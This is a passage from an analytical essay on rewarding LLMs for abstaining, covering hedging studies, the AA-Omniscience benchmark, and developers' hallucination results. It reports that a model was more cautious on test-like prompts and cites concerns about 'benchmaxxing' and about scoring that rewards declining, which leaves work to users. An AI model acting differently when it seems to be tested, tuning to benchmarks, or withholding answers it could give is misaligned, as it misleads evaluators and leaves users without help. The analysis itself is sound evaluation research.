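This evidence doesn't show whether credit for abstention would make long answers more accurate or only shorter and vaguer. The training experiments described earlier graded short answers or the final answers to problems, so the idea that errors would shift into long answers is still conjecture. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model under different rewards and count the true and false claims in their essays.

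### Errors in later turns

Most scoring experiments also end after one answer. In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the conversation's three turns on tasks that required citations. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and report that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often repeat an error even when they haven't seen their previous answer. Yu and colleagues also warn that repetition alone doesn't show that one error depends on another. A better test would be to correct the false reference in the conversation history and check whether the model still uses it in the next turn.

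In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions becoming narrower, for example moving from building a program to fixing one function. So we can't assume that later turns always make hallucination worse, and there is no evidence yet on how a scoring change would affect hallucination in later turns.

### Invented topics and obscure ones

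The choice of questions can also make a model look more cautious than it is. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers they had made up, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones.

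The HalluHard project's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, calls obscure facts a "dangerous middle zone", in which models have seen a little information about the subject and fill in the missing details with likely ones. This fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that a familiar name can switch off the model's default refusal. An invented name has no such effect, so a developer who tested abstention only on invented topics would probably overestimate how often the model abstains on real topics it doesn't know.

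Fan and colleagues also suggest that models guess about obscure items because a guess has some chance of being right. This explanation, which comes from Kalai and colleagues, is plausible, but Fan and colleagues didn't test it by varying the incentive to guess. Reasoning increased abstention for GPT-5.2 but not for DeepSeek.

Models abstained much more often on the short questions than on HalluHard's long ones. A model may therefore say "I don't know" when asked for the date of a painting, yet invent the date in an essay about the artist. This is the most direct reason to doubt that caution on a short-answer test carries over to long answers. But the result only compares two kinds of question, and nobody has shown that rewarding abstention on one increases errors on the other.

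### The same confident tone

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to check their consistency as well as their accuracy. The questions covered subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

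TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, says that when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. It also reports that on 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

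Gemini made a subtler mistake about how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August.

An agreement check might catch the football error, since the answer varied, but not an outdated figure that a model gives every day. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, says the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. Full Fact observed chatbots as they were and didn't change any scoring, so its findings don't show how a penalty would affect these errors.

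Citations can make a wrong answer look more reliable. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a 2026 study in which the start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so I would want human graders to confirm the findings before relying on them.

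### Does "I think" help?

A hedge such as "I think" could warn readers that an answer is doubtful, but it is useful only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

The evidence on hedging is thin. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same arithmetic problems with two kinds of prompt, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12–17% of its responses when the prompt praised caution, compared with 4% when it praised confidence and concision, and made four confident errors instead of eight.

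Accuracy was the same at the medium reasoning setting (62.5%), but at the high setting it was higher with praise for caution (79% against 67%). With only 24 runs in each condition, that gap is three answers. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the wording changed the mix of errors more than the model's ability, which seems right. The result also shows how a metric that counted only confident errors could improve while many wrong answers remained. However, they changed an instruction and didn't train the model under a new score.

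Even an accurate hedge helps only if people act on it. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute said people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems "because they overlook cues signalling errors", or because they trust the system's judgement over their own. They might overlook a cue like "I think" too, though this point is about automation in general and isn't a test of particular phrases.

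Penalising confident errors might lead models to add hedges that readers ignore, but this remains conjecture. In a Which? survey reported by TechRound, nearly half of UK adults who search with AI said they trust the information to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% of frequent users. Such trust could make hedges less effective, but the survey did not measure how people act after reading one.

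### Caution in tests and in ordinary use

A model might also be careful only when a prompt looks like a test. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic problems in two styles. The test-like prompts asked it to show its steps, while the everyday prompts asked only for the answer. With the test-like prompts, the model wrote roughly 300 to 360 more characters of reasoning on average, and its accuracy was 2 percentage points higher at medium reasoning effort and 12 points higher at high effort, with 50 runs in each condition.

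In another comparison, the model made two confident errors at each reasoning setting when prompts said that someone would review its reasoning, compared with four when they asked for a brief answer. But the review prompts also asked the model to show its steps, so we can't tell whether it made fewer errors because of the mention of a review or because it had to write out its working.

These experiments used one 20-billion-parameter model and no training, so they don't show whether a model that learned caution under a stated rubric would stay cautious without one. The models Terven and colleagues trained became more cautious in general, and their behavior depended little on the exact threshold, which suggests that the caution might carry over. But a single instruction to always guess removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA, so learned caution may not persist when the wording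 changes.

To test this directly, researchers could train a model with open rubrics and then ask it new questions without mentioning points, thresholds or "I don't know". If its error rate rose to that of a model trained without open rubrics, the improvement would be limited to prompts that state the scoring rule. Most users would then benefit only if developers added the rule to every conversation.

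### Work passed to the user

Ahmed and colleagues' experiment on references shows what can happen when a score gives full credit for declining. They asked GPT-OSS-20B for DOIs, the codes that identify academic papers. The strict prompt required exactly three DOIs and forbade hedging. The model complied in 35% of cases at medium reasoning effort and 25% at high effort.

A more lenient prompt allowed the model to give up to three DOIs, or to say it was uncertain and give none. The model got a perfect score under lenient scoring, but in about three quarters of cases it did so by giving no references, leaving the user to find them.

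Abstaining earned as much as the best possible answer, so a perfect score for declining most requests isn't evidence of good judgement. Declining may still have been right, since the model had no search tool. The grader checked only the number and format of the DOIs, so we don't know how many real references the model could have given. There were 20 requests in each condition, and the instructions changed along with the scoring, so the result doesn't show that scoring alone moved the work to the user.

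TruthRL reports that Llama left 45% of CRAG's questions unanswered after training with neutral credit, compared with none after training with binary rewards. The change in scoring therefore left people with more unanswered questions. They might search for themselves, ask an expert, give up or try a less cautious chatbot, but this is conjecture.

Checking an answer can also be a lot of work. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check the claims in ten HalluHard responses, partly because they had to understand the academic papers. Few users will do this, so for many of them a citation to a real but irrelevant paper is riskier than a citation to an invented one, which a quick search might expose.

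### What a fair total would count

A fair comparison would use the same base model and the same user requests under the old and new scoring. It would count true and false claims across whole conversations, including long answers, and report both the totals and the share that were false. It would also count the right answers the model withheld, for example by asking for a best guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did.

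Evaluators should count hedged errors separately and report how many right answers carry the same hedge. They should also count unsupported citations separately, but adding these faults together would count some claims more than once. Without search, for example, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's research claims had a bad reference and 83.9% lacked support from the source, a total of more than 100%.

The burden on the user is the hardest part to measure. Researchers could give people a task and record how long they take to reach a correct answer and how often they act on a false one. The result would depend partly on what the chatbot does when unsure. Yu and colleagues list searching, verifying, asking for clarification and referring the question to someone else as alternatives to a plain refusal, and any of these might leave the user with less to do.

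TruthRL's results show roughly how bad an unanswered question would have to be for binary rewards to give the better model. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an unanswered question loses w because the user has to look elsewhere. Per 100 CRAG questions, the model trained with binary rewards scores −14.4, and the one trained with neutral credit scores 22.4 − 45w. The second model scores higher as long as an unanswered question is less than about 0.82 times as bad as a wrong answer.

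That is a comfortable margin for short factual questions. It would shrink if the same training also made the model's essays less accurate or its citations less reliable, and nobody has measured either effect for TruthRL. The margin could also be quite different in ordinary use, where people ask easier questions.

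## Have benchmarks and developers changed, and did models follow?

These gains reach ordinary users only if developers pursue them. Kalai and colleagues expect developers to do so once prominent tests penalise wrong answers, because developers care about public scores. In 2025 there was little evidence for or against their prediction, since nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". A prominent test now penalises errors, and a year of results from the large developers is available.

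### The old tests and their successors

None of the ten benchmarks appears to have started deducting points for wrong answers, but leaderboards have changed which tests they use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages several benchmarks. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, the company removed MMLU-Pro, one of the ten, from the index and added AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge, which penalises wrong answers.

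Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current index, version 5.0, which combines nine tests. Only one of them, AA-Omniscience, explicitly scores a wrong answer lower than no answer. It accounts for 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The company now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" tests. But HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that succeeds Humanity's Last Exam, still counts only correct answers.

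Other changes are smaller. Artificial Analysis also ranks models on how well they make decisions, and that ranking includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, now gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But a model that submits nothing presumably gets no credit either, so a doubtful attempt still can't score lower than abstaining.

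### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models have to answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

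The main score, which the company now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. It equals right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, so its error penalty is 1 and its confidence threshold is 50%.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

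For example, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Of the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it got 86% wrong, which is 37% of all questions. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 6%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page for April 2026 supports this calculation, because it gives GPT-5.5 a net score of 20, which is 57 minus 37.

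The same report gives Claude Opus 4.7 a hallucination rate of 36%. Together with its net score of 26, this implies that it answered about 46% of questions correctly and 20% incorrectly. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 2.4 times as high as Opus 4.7's, but it gave only 1.9 times as many wrong answers. Excluding partial answers, 39% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, compared with 30% of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 does better on all three measures, but the difference looks largest when measured by hallucination rate.

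Some coverage gets the denominator of the hallucination rate wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%.

The rate also means little without accuracy. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

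### A year of results

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

The table shows how three developers' models scored on the first version of the test. Most of the figures come from the March 2026, April and September copies of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra's accuracy and hallucination rate, come from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Where a source gives only two of the figures, the others are calculated from those two. All columns except the last two show shares of all questions.

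| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
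| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 42% | 15% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

Small differences in net score mean little here. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 13 to 16 between the early reports and March 2026, and Opus 4.5's rose by about as much, probably because the questions or the grading changed.

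In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Its index uses 3,000 questions from this version. The company warns that most models score lower on it because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. Some models did better on the new version. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46 and Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, but neither change is evidence that the model improved.

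By the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, higher than Argon's 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confuses the net score with the hallucination rate when it describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, since a higher accuracy with so few errors would have put it in the top three on net score.

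Carbon's two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. About 7% of its answers were wrong, so it would score above zero with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer. None of the four models in the *Nature* experiment did so on SimpleQA, even when the question included the threshold. Carbon's result shows that a leading model can be accurate enough to pass a 90% threshold and still answer most of a hard test, though the comparison doesn't measure progress because the two tests use different questions.

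### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it declines to answer more often. The table helps separate the two. If a model had learned more facts but was just as willing to guess, wrong answers would become right ones and the share of questions it left unanswered wouldn't rise.

That is roughly what happened between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points, right answers rose by 16, and the share of partial or missing answers fell. GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than GPT-5 and was, if anything, more likely to guess.

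Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, wrong answers fell by 18 points, right answers rose by 6, and partial and missing answers together rose by 12. New knowledge can therefore account for at most a third of the drop in wrong answers.

Google's results show the second effect more clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro but gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 29%, so it wasn't simply withholding answers at random. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 made a similar gain over Opus 4.6. These are the best examples of released models making far fewer false claims without losing right answers, though only on this kind of question.

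Argon went further and gave up some accuracy. It had the same net score as Astra on the old version, with 12 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 12 fewer wrong ones. Astra is clearly better if wrong answers carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 29 and Astra about 6. We don't know how many of Argon's withheld answers would have been right, because nobody has published what it would have answered if told to guess.

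### A penalty that some developers ignore

OpenAI's hallucination rate rose from 51% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-5.2 and 86% for GPT-5.5, then fell back to 51% for Astra. If a public penalty controlled how developers train their models, rates should have fallen fairly steadily after November 2025. OpenAI must have known about the test, because some of the researchers who proposed penalising errors work there, and bb.lv reports that Artificial Analysis had early access to GPT-5.5.

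GPT-5.2's results show one reason a developer might accept more errors. With medium reasoning effort, it got 38% of the questions right and 38% wrong. At the highest effort, it got 44% right and 45% wrong. The extra reasoning slightly lowered its net score but would be a clear improvement on a test that counts only right answers.

Anthropic's hallucination rates haven't fallen steadily either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when unsure than Opus 4.8, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Its net score still rose by 7 points. A model can guess more and still score higher under a penalty of 1 if enough of the new answers are right.

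Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means it got 22% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. It gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon. Both developers could see the same scoring rule, yet the models they released differ greatly in how readily they risk a wrong answer.

### Did the test cause the improvement?

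The timing suggests that AA-Omniscience may have influenced Google. Early coverage of the test put Gemini 3 Pro first but drew attention to its hallucination rate. The test entered the Intelligence Index in January 2026, and by early March Google had Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same accuracy and about half the hallucination rate. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, had a rate of 82% in the March results. Google either didn't make the same changes to Flash-Lite or made them without the same effect.

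xAI's Grok made a similar change. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports 22% for its successor in March 2026, which was then a record. It was well behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index as a whole, so avoiding errors may have been a way for xAI to stand out.

However, some models were cautious before there was a penalty for wrong answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six months before AA-Omniscience existed, has a hallucination rate of 29% with reasoning on. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, has a rate of 42%, which is also lower than Astra's. Both models know much less than current ones, and Llama's net score is about −30. But they show that even without this leaderboard, developers had reasons to train models to abstain, or did so by accident.

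Newer models may also be larger, and developers have changed their training data and methods in ways they don't fully disclose. Larger size would mainly explain the gains in accuracy. Web search can't explain the improvement on AA-Omniscience, because the test doesn't allow it, but it could explain why a chatbot with search makes fewer mistakes in everyday use. The training experiments described earlier show that a penalty in the reward can produce this kind of caution, but they don't show that Google or OpenAI used one.

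Developers may also tune their models to the test. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report in which two sources worried that Argon suffered from "benchmaxxing", or raising test scores at the expense of the product. If they are right, this supports Kalai and colleagues' premise that scores influence developers, but also makes the scores less informative about ordinary use.

Artificial Analysis has checked whether models memorised its public questions. Across 86 models, net scores on its public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so models don't seem to have memorised the public ones. Both sets contain the same kind of question, so the check wouldn't detect a model that had learned to be careful with short factual questions but guessed elsewhere.

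### How much caution is worth on the index

The overall index gives developers a fairly weak reason to reduce guessing. Suppose a model's results on the old version changed from Astra's to Argon's. Under the current weights, the 12-point drop in accuracy would lower its index score by 1.2 points, and the drop in its hallucination rate from 51% to 15% would raise the score by 1.8, for a net gain of 0.6 points.

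That could matter when scores are close. In November, Carbon led the index with 59, one point ahead of Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Astra. But if the same caution made the model decline questions it would have got right on HLE-Diamond, a loss of 6 percentage points there would cancel the gain. When only one test in a group has a penalty, it mostly rewards a model that is cautious on that test alone.

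The index also has a flaw that the net score avoids: an extra right answer can lower a model's score. A model with Fable 5.1's results has 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 partial or missing. If it correctly answered one more question that it had left unanswered, its accuracy would rise by a point, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% (22 of the 32 responses that weren't correct) to 71% (22 of 31). Its index score would fall by about 0.01 points. The effect is tiny, but no scoring rule should take points off for an extra right answer. Using the net score in the index would fix this.

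### What developers report

Developers usually publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks, called a system card or model card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score, calculated as correct answers minus incorrect ones, the same rule AA-Omniscience uses. Readers of the card can therefore see the trade-off between knowledge and guessing, at least when each incorrect answer subtracts one point.

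OpenAI used a different measure for GPT-5.5. According to bb.lv, it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but the number of factual errors in responses fell by only 3%, possibly because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each response. OpenAI cautions that these conversations aren't representative of its traffic. If GPT-5.4 made most of the flagged mistakes, the comparison could also favor GPT-5.5, because a new model that was no more accurate overall might still do better on those conversations.

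Google's documents for Argon include a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises them as showing that hallucinations are down, which fits Artificial Analysis' results. But he complains that Google switches between comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

The three developers use three kinds of evidence in their system cards, so the cards are little use for comparing companies. The shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered on a common test would be more informative than any single rate, and readers could apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

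OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but GPT-5.5's results don't clearly violate that commitment. Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers is consistent with the ranking, so a developer could follow it and still release a model that guesses at almost everything.

### Do users want a model that says "I don't know"?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made the commercial objection in The Conversation in September 2025. He argued that people are used to confident answers and would soon abandon a ChatGPT that said "I don't know" to, say, 30% of their questions. He added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service that answers millions of questions a day. On this view, developers let models guess because it is more profitable, and a new benchmark wouldn't change that.

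Zhou and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) examined human preference data used in post-training and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. This bias is a problem for the proposed remedy as well as for sales. If developers train models on such ratings, the models could learn to sound sure even after every leaderboard had adopted a penalty.

But ratings of this kind reflect which answers people like, and people may not know whether those answers are true. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in most conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects.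 So at least some hedges do help people, which the evidence on automation in general had left in doubt, but the loss of trust is a drawback for developers.

Neither study tested Xing's prediction that users would leave. People may dislike abstentions more than hedged answers, which still give them something. But someone who has been misled by an invented citation may value a chatbot that admits ignorance. Ratings of single answers can't capture that, because the harm from an invented citation comes later.

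The 30% figure also depends on what people ask. Argon gave partial answers or none to 42% of the questions on the first version of AA-Omniscience, but those questions are hard, and it had to answer them without search. An equally cautious model would decline far fewer everyday questions, because it would know or could look up more of the answers.

The cost objection applies much more to some methods than to others. The agreement check would be expensive for a free chatbot, but a model that has learned to abstain in training needs only one response, and "I don't know" is short. Grok 4.20 was cheaper to use than Grok 4 and had a much lower hallucination rate. Argon used about 62,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 27,000 for Astra, but most of those tasks involve work such as coding, so the difference doesn't show that caution made Argon expensive.

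Xing accepts that estimating uncertainty is worth the cost where errors are expensive, as in medicine or managing infrastructure. Developers could therefore sell businesses cautious models and sell everyone else models that decline to answer less often. One model could serve both groups if it followed a stated confidence threshold, and Kalai and colleagues hope open rubrics will encourage models to do so.

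There is no good market evidence yet on whether the public prefers models that guess less. Google first offered both Argon and Carbon to people working in cyber defence, so early use of them doesn't show much about public demand. One reviewer's opinion is also limited evidence, but thezvi noted that Argon hallucinates less and still preferred the OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Astra and Fable, which guess much more often.
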